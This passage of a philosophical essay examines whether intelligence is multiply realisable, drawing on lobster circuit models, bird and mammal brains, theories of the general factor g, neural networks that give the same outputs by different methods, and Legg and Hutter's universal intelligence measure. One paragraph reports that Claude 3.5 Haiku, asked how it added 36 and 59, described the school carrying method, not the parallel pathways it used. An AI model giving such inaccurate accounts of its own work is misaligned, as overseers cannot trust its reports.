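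In about four million of them, or 20%, the cells burst in the right order. The researchers also applied a stricter standard, accepting a circuit only if each of 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of a cycle, fell within two standard deviations of the average in recordings from 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, which included all 150 combinations of cells. The paper compares two circuits that produce very similar rhythms, although every conductance it lists for them (a measure of how easily current flows) differs by at least a factor of three.

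Two standard deviations is a generous margin, since it allows a cycle to last anywhere from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. So the researchers picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 such circuits, respectively, and in these groups most connections still varied from absent to as strong as the model allowed.

But nearly 98% of the circuits failed the stricter standard. The connection from LP to PY had to be weak in almost every circuit that passed, and the choice of pacemaker largely determined the rhythm's speed. Circuits with identical connections could produce very different rhythms if their cells differed, so whether one setting works depends on the others. Prinz and colleagues add that real circuits must also keep working when chemical signals alter their cells and connections, which could rule out more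 combinations.

The simulation shows that many settings would work, but not that lobsters have them. Earlier experiments provide some evidence that real animals vary this much, since they found severalfold differences between animals in the currents of the same identified cell. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) studied this question experimentally in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*. Nowotny and Rabinovich are more critical in *Models Wagging the Dog*, where they discuss whether a database of models is a suitable way to study how real circuits vary.

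This result is less surprising given that a circuit has many more adjustable properties than its output has features, so many settings can lead to the same output. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls the differences in settings "cryptic" because the normal output hides them, and notes that disturbing the circuits can reveal them. For example, injecting current can shift the timing of the bursts in a way that depends on how strongly the cells are connected. Likewise, the two sorting programs gave the same answers until a hardware fault made their mistakes differ.

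Polger and Shapiro would not count most of this as multiple realisation. In the comments on their post *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, which is about their 2016 book, Aizawa raised the reflex that steadies our vision when we move our heads. The reflex has to adjust as a child's head grows, so it seems to keep its function while its parts change. Polger and Shapiro replied that multiple realisation is supposed to stop scientists from explaining a function in physical terms, and that nobody had thought such compensating adjustments do that. They also point out that two crows do not have different ways of realising a wing just because one has more feathers.

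By this standard, most of the lobster circuits differ only as the crows do, because the same three types of cell inhibit one another with different strengths. The best candidates for multiple realisation are the successful circuits in which a connection has zero strength, because these have a different wiring diagram. Even some of these might have failed if the model had included cells that fire chaotically on their own.

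### Crows, parrots and primates

Comparisons with birds bear more directly on intelligence. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* lists abilities that researchers have found in crows and their relatives, including making tools, planning for future needs and reasoning about causes. Pigeons can recognise complex patterns and discriminate between numbers. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* compares ravens with our closest relatives, the great apes.

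Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor roughly 300 million years ago, and their brains look very different. Mammals have a neocortex, a layered sheet of tissue involved in perception, planning and language. Birds lack a neocortex, and the corresponding part of their brain, the pallium, consists mostly of clusters of cells. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* concludes from many studies that complex cognition does not require the brain architecture of a primate, or even of a mammal.

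Birds also have small brains, but some pack many neurons into them. In 2016 Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons of parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, by breaking brain tissue down into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei. *Bird brains* reports that these birds had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. *Avian pallial circuits and cognition* (Güntürkün, 2021) reports that they also have more than half of their neurons in the pallium, compared with around 19% in primates. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which bird species with more neurons in the pallium tended to be more innovative. If the number of neurons in this region is what matters, clever birds and primates are more alike than their brain sizes suggest.

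Polger and Shapiro (2017) argue in *Bird Brains* that birds and mammals are also alike in their wiring. Their example is hearing. They grant for the sake of argument that birds and mammals hear in psychologically similar ways, although they doubt that animals with such different lives have exactly the same psychology. But they deny that the brains differ in a way that matters. The neurons that process sound in a bird's pallium look very similar to those in a mammal's neocortex and have nearly identical connections. Harvey Karten, who had compared the two since the 1960s, thought the cells perform similar or even identical operations.

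On this view, layers and clusters differ only in where the cells are, much as two radios can have the same circuit with the parts laid out differently. Birds and mammals then fail the second question on the checklist, because their hearing circuits belong to the same neuroscientific kind. Some researchers dispute that the cells are so similar. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* claims that birds lack pyramidal neurons, whose long extensions connect distant regions in mammals, and would therefore need more neurons to perform the same computations.

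Polger and Shapiro also cited evidence, which they called provisional, that the two structures descend from a common ancestral one. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, casts doubt on this. The researchers compared chicks, geckos and mice, which all have sensory circuits with three stages. One type of neuron receives sensory signals relayed by the thalamus, a second integrates them, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain.

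The researchers injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that marks newly made cells, to find out when each station forms. The earliest neurons in one of the chick's two circuits became the receiving station, whereas a mouse makes other cortical neurons first. This circuit also grows from a different region of the embryonic pallium. The researchers then compared gene activity and found that inhibitory neurons were very similar in chicks and mice, but most excitatory neurons developed into different types. They concluded that the circuits probably evolved separately and converged on a similar function.

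Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared cells from chickens, mice and reptiles and found a similar pattern. Birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with the other animals, but excitatory neurons outside the hippocampal regions have diverged.

In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, a co-author of the first study, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The end products seem to function similarly, but the embryos build them in radically different ways. The circuits therefore differ in how they develop, but not necessarily in how they work. The differences in gene activity would satisfy the checklist only if they changed how the neurons process signals, which the developmental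 evidence does not establish.

In one respect, convergence gives critics of multiple realisation a better argument than common descent did, because it answers Shapiro's objection to comparing inherited structures. If bird and mammal circuits evolved separately and still ended up with the same three stations, perhaps few other arrangements would have worked. Mathematical modelling by Rueda-Alaña and colleagues suggests that similar functional constraints shaped the components of both circuits. At a larger scale, *Connectomes* reports that the pigeon's forebrain has the modules and highly connected hubs typical of mammals. Güntürkün describes a region of the bird pallium that does work equivalent to that of our prefrontal cortex, by similar neurobiological means, although the two did not descend from the same structure.

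But evolution could only modify what was already there, and both lineages started with neurons, including inhibitory types that they still share. These shared materials may explain the similarity as much as the demands of intelligence do. The similarity is good evidence that vertebrate brains tend towards certain designs, but weak evidence about what engineers could build from other components. Mallatt and Feinberg (2021), in *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, call a similar middle position "constrained multiple realizability", though they apply it to consciousness, not intelligence.

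Shared wiring is also a problematic test of whether two brains are the same realiser. Levin (2016), reviewing *The Multiple Realization Book*, asks whether the similarities that Polger and Shapiro rely on are physical or functional. A wiring pattern is defined by which parts affect which others, and silicon components could have the same pattern. If the pattern is enough to put a crow's brain and a monkey's brain in one kind, a chip with that pattern seems to belong there too. Levin suggests that criteria this liberal would describe multiple realisation better than identity. Functionalists could then accept everything Polger and Shapiro claim about birds and still hold that the material does not matter.

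### Equal scores and different brain correlates

Members of one species might also use different parts of the brain for the same ability. Experimenters have rerouted signals from the eyes of young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the animals could still see. Levin reports that Polger and Shapiro do not accept this as multiple realisation, because the rewired ferrets did worse than normal ones on several visual tests, so the abilities were not quite the same. They also argue that the ferrets' vision was close to normal only to the extent that cells in the hearing area had rearranged themselves to resemble the visual area, so the mechanisms were not very different.

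In people, the evidence comes mostly from brain scans. In 2005 Richard Haier and colleagues used magnetic resonance imaging to compare intelligence with the local volume of grey matter, which contains most of the cell bodies, and white matter, which consists mainly of the fibres that connect them. *Sex differences in the IQ-white matter microstructure relationship* reports that, in this study, women with higher scores tended to have more white matter in the frontal lobe, while men with higher scores tended to have more grey matter in the frontal and parietal lobes. Men and women do not differ in general intelligence, so the same level of ability seems to have two different physical bases.

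Later research gives this mixed support. Burgaleta and colleagues found almost the reverse pattern for women, whose scores correlated with total grey matter but not significantly with white matter. For men they found no significant relationship with any of the total volumes. The studies may disagree partly because Haier's team looked at particular regions and Burgaleta's at the whole brain. Yang, Liu and colleagues tested 370 healthy young adults on a non-verbal reasoning test (*Females and Males Rely on Different Cortical Regions in Raven's Matrices Reasoning*, 2014). Men and women scored equally well on average, but the relationship between scores and regional grey matter again differed between the sexes. This supports the general claim that the brain correlates of scores differ by sex, but not the specific contrast between grey and white matter.

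Even a reliable difference in correlates would not show that two groups reason differently. Suppose everyone's score is their units of grey matter plus their units of white matter, and each group has three people. In the first group, everyone has five units of white matter, and their grey matter measures three, five and seven units. In the second, everyone has five units of grey matter, and their white matter measures three, five and seven units. Both groups have scores of 8, 10 and 12. Scores correlate perfectly with grey matter in the first group and with white matter in the second, even though every score is calculated in the same way.

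A correlation across people identifies what varies with their scores, which may be only a small part of what produces them. The scans therefore do not answer the second question on the checklist, because two brains can differ in the volume of a region and still use the same kind of mechanism. To count as evidence of multiple realisation, the finding would need to be about the steps people use to solve the problems.

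### One general factor or many small abilities

Test scores alone raise a similar problem. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that scores on different mental tests correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. People who know more words, for instance, also tend to be better at completing visual patterns. According to Marsman and Rhemtulla's *Guest Editors' Introduction* to a special issue on network psychometrics (2022), Spearman proposed a theory of general intelligence in 1927, in which a single stable trait that nobody can observe directly produces the scores on every test.

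The statistical part of this theory has held up well. A general factor, *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. The pattern is imperfect, and *g versus c* notes that real test data often include some zero or negative correlations. But psychologists disagree more about what *g* is than about whether they can calculate it. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, and others have proposed mental speed.

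In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the positive manifold does not require a general ability at all. He suggested that each test draws on many small, independent elements of the mind, and that tests correlate because they draw on some of the same ones. A version with six abilities and three tests is small enough to work through:

| Test | Abilities it uses |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
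| C | 1, 2, 5, 6 |

Suppose each person has an even chance of having each ability, independently of the others, and a test awards one point for every relevant ability. Someone with abilities 1, 2 and 3 scores 3 on test A, 1 on test B and 2 on test C. Each ability contributes a variance of ¼, and each test draws on four abilities, so the variance of each test is 1. Any two tests share two abilities, so their covariance is 2 × ¼ = ½. The correlation between any two tests is therefore 0.5, although no ability contributes to all three.

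Spearman's theory can produce the same correlations. If each score is the sum of a general ability and an ability used only by that test, all independent and equally variable, then half of the variance in each test comes from the general ability, and every correlation is again 0.5. A statistician who saw only the correlations from Thomson's version would find a general factor that accounted for half the variance in each test, a share within the usual range for real data.

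The overlap can also be random. If there are 1,000 elements and each test draws on 500 of them at random, two tests will share about 250, and the correlation will again be about 0.5. Thomson's theory also implies that tests of completely separate elements would not correlate, but *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that such tests seem impossible to develop.

A total score can still be informative if Thomson is right. Adding up tests A, B and C counts each of the six abilities twice, so the total measures how many abilities a person has. It could predict success at school or work very well, provided these also depend on many of the abilities. But it would summarise the abilities rather than measure a further one that causes them. Researchers who extract a general factor from the scores of AI models can interpret it in the same two ways.

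The theories do predict different effects when an ability changes. Losing ability 1 lowers scores on tests A and C but not on test B, while losing some of Spearman's general ability lowers scores on all three. As with the lobster circuits, an intervention can distinguish between explanations that fit the normal outputs equally well.

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, called mutualism. On this theory, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary may understand the instructions for a puzzle better, and practice with puzzles may help the child work out the meanings of new words. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* adds that these effects don't have to be strong or equal in both directions, and that not every ability has to affect every other.

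A simplified version of the theory gives the same numbers as before. Suppose three abilities eventually settle at levels *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and each has its own starting allowance, *k*₁, *k*₂ or *k*₃, which varies independently from person to person. Each ability settles at its allowance plus one-fifth of the other two levels:

*x*₁ = *k*₁ + 0.2(*x*₂ + *x*₃), and likewise for *x*₂ and *x*₃.

A person whose allowances are all 6 settles at 10 on each ability, because 6 + 0.2 × 20 = 10. Raising only the first allowance to 9.6 increases all three levels, to 14, 11 and 11. If the three allowances are equally variable across a population, the correlation between any two of the final levels is exactly 0.5. We therefore cannot tell from the correlations alone whether people have a general ability, many overlapping abilities or a few that strengthen one another.

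Following people over time can provide better evidence. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, Kievit and colleagues (2017) studied 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with higher vocabulary scores made greater gains in reasoning, and those with higher reasoning scores made greater gains in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a general-factor model or a third model based on investment theory. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019) replicated the result with 227 children aged 6 to 8 and used a simulation to show that a dataset of similar size could have favoured the other models if those had been true.

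These studies support mutual influence between two abilities, but they do not show that it explains the whole positive manifold. They were also observational, so something unmeasured, such as good teaching, might have contributed to both kinds of gain. Thomson's theory was not among the three that the 2017 study compared, and overlapping abilities could also help one another grow.

These theories are competing accounts of how the same people produce their scores, so this is not yet a case of multiple realisation. Researchers would first have to find that some people's scores come from a general ability and other people's from many small abilities, or that a machine produces the human pattern of scores differently from people.

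## Neural networks that give the same outputs in different ways

The steps behind an answer are easier to study in artificial neural networks than in people. A network consists of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, change during training. Researchers can train two networks to give the same outputs and then look for differences inside them, because they can record every neuron and alter any weight.

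### One sum, two methods

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at ten ends at one, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a dial of 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add on a dial of 59, which allows only 59 × 59 = 3,481 questions. The two networks they examined most closely both reached perfect accuracy. The researchers concluded that one used a method they call the Clock, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described, and that the other used a new method, the Pizza.

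Both methods begin by representing each number as a point on a circle. On a dial of 12 the points are 30° apart, and the sum 10 + 3 goes like this:

| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Place the numbers | 10 at 300°, 3 at 90° | 10 at 300°, 3 at 90° |
| Combine them | Add the angles to get 390°, a full turn plus 30° | Find the point halfway between them, which is inside the circle in the direction of 15° |
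| Read off the answer | 30° is the position of 1 | Double the angle to get 30°, the position of 1 |

A network stores each point as a pair of coordinates, not as an angle. The coordinates are (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. The Clock multiplies them according to two rules from trigonometry:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

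This gives (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30°. The Pizza averages the coordinates instead, which gives (0.25, 0.07), in the direction of 15°. It then uses absolute values to approximate doubling the angle to 30°, without multiplying one input by the other.

Doubling the midpoint's angle works because all pairs with the same answer have midpoints on a single line through the centre. The midpoint of 0 and 1 is at 15°, and twice 15° is 30°, which points to 1. The midpoint of 5 and 8 is directly opposite, at 195°, and twice 195° is 390°, which also points to 1. The area closer to one line than to any other looks like two opposite slices of pizza.

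The Pizza works poorly when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the dial. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the answers are 8 and 10. A dial of 59 has no exact opposites, but the midpoints of near-opposites are so close to the centre that they are hard to tell apart. The network gets around this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

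The networks give the same answers, so Zhong and colleagues needed finer measurements to distinguish them. A network gives every possible answer a score and outputs the one with the highest score. With the Clock, the correct answer's score should not depend on how far apart the two inputs are. With the Pizza, it should fall as their midpoint approaches the centre. For 0 + 1, the midpoint is 0.97 of the way from the centre to the circle, but for 10 + 3 it is 0.26. Zhong and colleagues measured how little the scores depend on the distance between inputs, using a quantity called distance irrelevance that runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

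The researchers also calculated how slightly moving the point for one input would change the scores. Moving either point has the same effect on an average, but not on a product. On a scale where 100% means that the two inputs have identical effects, the Pizza network scored 99.37% and the Clock network 33.36%. They also removed all but three circles from each network. The Clock network still answered every question correctly, but the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%, and to 32.8% when only one circle was left.

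The two networks differed slightly in the design of their *attention*, a mechanism that controls how much each input contributes and can also multiply. It was adjustable in the Clock network and fixed in the Pizza network. As the researchers moved from one design to the other in small steps, the usual method changed quite sharply, though some networks seemed to combine both. Only about a third of the single-layer networks in these experiments arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later research to analyse in detail.

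### Whether the methods are really different

Two papers with overlapping authors question whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats them as two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, a number can be identified from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 fits both. In the networks, each group of neurons similarly narrows the answer to a set of roughly suitable numbers, and together the groups single out one.

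McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard search procedure that one programmer might write with a linked list and another with a queue. Whether the networks use one process or two then depends on how coarsely we describe processes. Bechtel and Mundale made a similar argument about brains.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further and claim that the Clock does not arise in practice. They analysed hundreds of trained networks, as well as the two that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples. In both published examples, the neurons just after the attention stage formed a filled disc, as the Pizza predicts, rather than the circle the Clock predicts. Networks of another design, which received the two numbers side by side, formed a doughnut shape that preserves both angles. Since the disc is a flattened doughnut,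 the researchers count all these networks as one family.

If they are right, the Clock network is a poor example of a separate algorithm. But the networks responded differently to small changes and to the loss of circles, so they do differ in a way that their answers do not show. Researchers still dispute whether the difference is large enough to count as a difference in process. In a 2026 study of modular addition, discussed below, Sager and colleagues still treat the Pizza as an alternative to the method their networks learned.

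### Two networks that draw the same skull

A larger contrast comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. They chose their favourites from 15 images at a time, and the site produced variations on those for the next round. A small neural network drew each picture by taking the position of each pixel and returning its colour, so the picture shows all of the network's outputs.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a second network trained to draw one of these pictures, a skull. This network had the same arrangement of neurons but started with random weights. It was trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The skull it learned to draw looks identical to the first network's.

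The researchers then displayed each neuron's activity as a separate picture. In the evolved network, the patterns were symmetrical from the early layers onwards, and particular neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, they were irregular patches, and the two sides of the face did not match until the final layer.

Changing a single weight in the evolved network might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, but the picture still looked like a skull, whereas changing one in the trained network produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues say that the evolved network has a *unified factored representation*, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the trained network's representation a *fractured entangled representation*. They chose examples to show both networks at their best, and they released the full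 set.

Kumar and colleagues also changed many weights at once in random directions, to test whether the trained network was just as orderly as the evolved one but with its order spread across combinations of neurons rather than visible in single ones. The trained network still looked disordered, while the evolved skull kept varying in meaningful ways.

Gradient descent does not always produce this disorder. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that it finds well-organised solutions, but only for a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network that learns to compress the first network's internal activity, and penalised the first for activity that was hard to compress. The penalised network drew a nearly identical butterfly with visibly more regular neurons.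 On a modular division task, the same penalty typically reduced the training needed to master unseen questions by a factor of about twelve.

Breeding pictures does not guarantee the neat organisation of the original skull network either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with AI models that interpret images. Changing the weights of one resulting skull network altered the picture fairly smoothly and mostly left a recognisable skull, but the changes did not correspond to separate features such as an opening mouth.

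Kumar and colleagues predicted that fractured networks would be worse at learning. Two of them tested this in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026). They trained each network to open the skull's mouth and then close it, repeating this thirty times and showing the network only part of the picture. The evolved network kept the rest of the face intact, while the other network's skull gradually deteriorated. When the new target was an X painted on one side of the face, which does not fit the evolved network's symmetry, both networks forgot a great deal.

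Most of the new targets came from altering weights in the evolved network, which might have given it an unfair advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore used an image-editing model to make others, in which the mouth opened differently or the nose was smaller. The evolved network again forgot less, although they acknowledge that some of these targets worked less well. The experiments support the prediction for a few small pictures, but cannot show how much the same problem affects large models.

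### Orbits without Newton's law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) compares a network with a scientific theory, whereas the skull experiment compared two networks. Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the paths of planets, and it learned to predict them accurately. They then asked whether it had also learned the law that explains these paths.

A model could accurately predict where a planet will go next from the shape of its orbit, without representing the force described by Isaac Newton's law of gravity. That law gives the force between two bodies as *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by gravity.

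Vafa and colleagues used a test they call an inductive bias probe. It gives a trained model a small amount of new data and examines how the model extrapolates from them:

1. Train the model to predict orbits.
2. Train it a little further on a small set of examples in which the correct output is the force on the planet, including its direction.
3. Have it predict the force at other points.
4. Use symbolic regression, a method that searches for an equation to fit a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions follow.

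The equation that fitted the model's predictions was nonsensical. If the model had represented orbits using Newton's law, it should have needed only a few examples to predict the other forces correctly.

The result shows that the model did not readily generalise in a Newtonian way, but it does not show how the model predicted the orbits. The model might have contained information from which the force could be calculated, and the short extra training might have failed to bring that out. Vafa and colleagues ask what such a model's extrapolations tend towards, if not a known theory. Researchers would have to trace this model's internal steps to find out, as others have done with models that do arithmetic.

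### Addition inside language models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have fractured representations too. They cite GPT-3, a model from 2020. When they asked GPT-3 how many things someone with 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers has, it correctly answered nine in all three trials. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered ten every time. They conclude that GPT-3 used different procedures for different kinds of object. The errors are only weak evidence of this, because a single adding procedure would also give the wrong total if it received the wrong number of geese.

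*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, traces the internal steps by which the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used parallel pathways. One estimated the size of the answer, and another worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the answer ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

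The school method gives the same answer, so no one could have told from the sum alone that the explanation was wrong. An explanation is also an output, and the model could have learned to write it from human explanations of arithmetic, separately from learning to do the arithmetic. A test that asks a system to show its working may therefore measure its knowledge of accepted methods without revealing the method it used.

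A more recent result suggests that language models can have a unified method of addition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes research by Feucht and colleagues on another model, Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the model used the same base-10 mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month comes six months after August. The fracture hypothesis might lead us to expect a separate mechanism for each.

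### Evidence that networks converge

Some researchers think networks become more alike internally as they improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained for different purposes and on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They reason that pictures and texts are both products of the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should come to represent the same underlying structure. They expect larger models trained on more varied data and tasks to do so more fully. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

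Comparing two networks neuron by neuron is seldom useful, since there is no reason for the tenth neuron in one to do the same job as the tenth in the other. Researchers often compare which items each network treats as similar instead. Suppose two networks both place cats next to dogs, bees next to wasps, and oaks next to pines. The networks match locally, because each item has the same nearest neighbour in both. They would still differ globally if one placed the insects closer to the mammals than to the trees and the other did the reverse.

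The original evidence for the hypothesis came from the overlap between neighbours. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues for a narrower "Aristotelian" version, which claims convergence only for local neighbourhoods. According to Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, the reason for this restriction is that after a statistical correction, neighbour overlap still grew with model size, but most of the growth in a measure of global similarity disappeared. They show that the correction could have removed that growth because of how it handles the best score from comparisons of many layers, and they consider global convergence an open question.

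*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds some convergence at the global scale as well, in the relations among items, but this convergence weakens as the test requires distances to match more closely. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers do not agree on what the networks are converging towards. Whether capable networks are alike thus depends partly on how exact the likeness has to be.

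Even strong convergence in representations would not show that networks use the same process, because they could use similar representations differently. Zhong and colleagues found circular representations in both of their example networks, and thought the networks' methods differed only in the later steps. However, the hypothesis concerns increasingly capable models, so the skull experiment, which used tiny networks that each draw one picture, is not a counterexample.

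In line with Block's Disney Principle, convergence counts against the idea that capable systems could be organised in almost any way. But modern networks also share training methods and learn largely from data that people produced, so their similarities, as with bird and mammal brains, may come partly from a shared starting point.

### Agreement on a test and differences beyond it

Two networks can give the same outputs on a limited range of inputs and different outputs beyond it, like the two versions of insertion sort that agreed on single digits. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a function that turns negative numbers positive, so that both −0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5. Between −1 and 1, its graph is a V. A wave that repeats this V gives the same values in that range. But at 1.5, the original function gives 1.5 and the wave gives 0.5.

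The skull networks gave the same output at every pixel, so no new input within the picture could tell them apart. To find a difference, Kumar and colleagues had to change the weights, and Lehman and Stanley had to train the networks further. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fractured representations as arising where two systems look the same to observers but respond differently to interventions.

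On the behavioural view of intelligence, what a person would say after being taught something belongs to their output profile, because a lesson is one of the inputs they can receive. But retraining a network whose weights normally stay fixed changes the system, so its later outputs do not obviously belong to the original's profile. A behaviourist could therefore say that the skull networks have equal abilities now and differ only in what engineers could turn them into. Someone who thinks intelligence includes the ability to learn would count this as a difference in intelligence, at least in systems that keep learning while in use.

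Further training and damage can also reveal differences between networks that use the same algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31. Standard training left about a third of the 256 neurons in the first layer almost unused. Networks trained with a modified rule, which gave every neuron a learning signal of the same size, used nearly all of them. The researchers' checks indicated that both kinds of network used the same method, based on angles around a circle. Accuracy on unseen sums was similar, at 99.8% with standard training and 97.6% with the modified rule.

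The researchers then deleted neurons one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss would do the most harm. Accuracy fell below half after 23 deletions in the concentrated network and after 61 in the distributed one. When the researchers removed the neurons with the weakest outgoing connections instead, the concentrated network did better, because it could lose its unused neurons without harm. It stayed above 90% accuracy until 62% of its neurons were gone, compared with 20% for the distributed network.

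The concentrated network also learned subtraction faster, in 640 passes through the training data, while the distributed network took 1,540. A new network took 1,410, so learning addition first gave the distributed network no advantage. Much of the difference came from the concentrated network's spare neurons. When Sager and colleagues removed them before retraining, it needed 1,204 passes, compared with 652 in a matching test that kept them. How widely the networks spread the same method across their neurons could therefore affect how they coped with damage and how quickly they learned.

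## Measures of intelligence that look only at performance

Networks that give the same answers can still differ in how quickly they learn a new task or how well they withstand damage. Whether a measure of intelligence reflects these differences depends on what it scores. Several of the best-known measures score only a system's performance, so they express the behavioural view as a formula or a set of tests.

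### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this precise, they imagine an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar each time it guesses the number of heads correctly. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

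The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*.

The symbols have these meanings:

- *π* is the agent's policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any possible history of observations, rewards and actions.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
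- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment *μ*.
- *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

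Suppose there were only two environments, one that takes 3 bits to describe and one that takes 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent whose expected reward is 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.4 in the other scores 0.8/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.1125. An agent with these two rewards swapped scores 0.075.

Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so they already favour people who look for simple patterns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor, though it welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions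 in many environments. Infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, so some weighting is unavoidable, but it need not be based on simplicity.

The formula gives specialists a low score. Deep Blue would do extremely well in the chess environment, but this environment has a small weight and Deep Blue would fail in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter argue that even a very basic learner, which records the reward that followed each action and usually repeats the most rewarding action, would score higher.

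The formula has no term for how the agent chooses its actions. In another of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent can go up or down, and it earns a reward whenever its action differs from the previous one. Suppose one program works out this rule from its record of past rewards and then alternates. A second program looks up each action in a table of what the first program would do after every possible history. The environment receives only the actions, so it gives both programs the same rewards. The same is true in every other environment, so both programs have the same *V* in each one and their scores are equal.

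A table of every history would be infinite, because the turns never end, but a large enough finite table could come arbitrarily close to the score of the program it copies. The reward on turn *k* of the alternating game is 2^(−*k*), so the rewards after turn ten add up to less than 0.001. Total reward has a limit in every other environment too, so for any given policy the reward still to come eventually becomes negligible.

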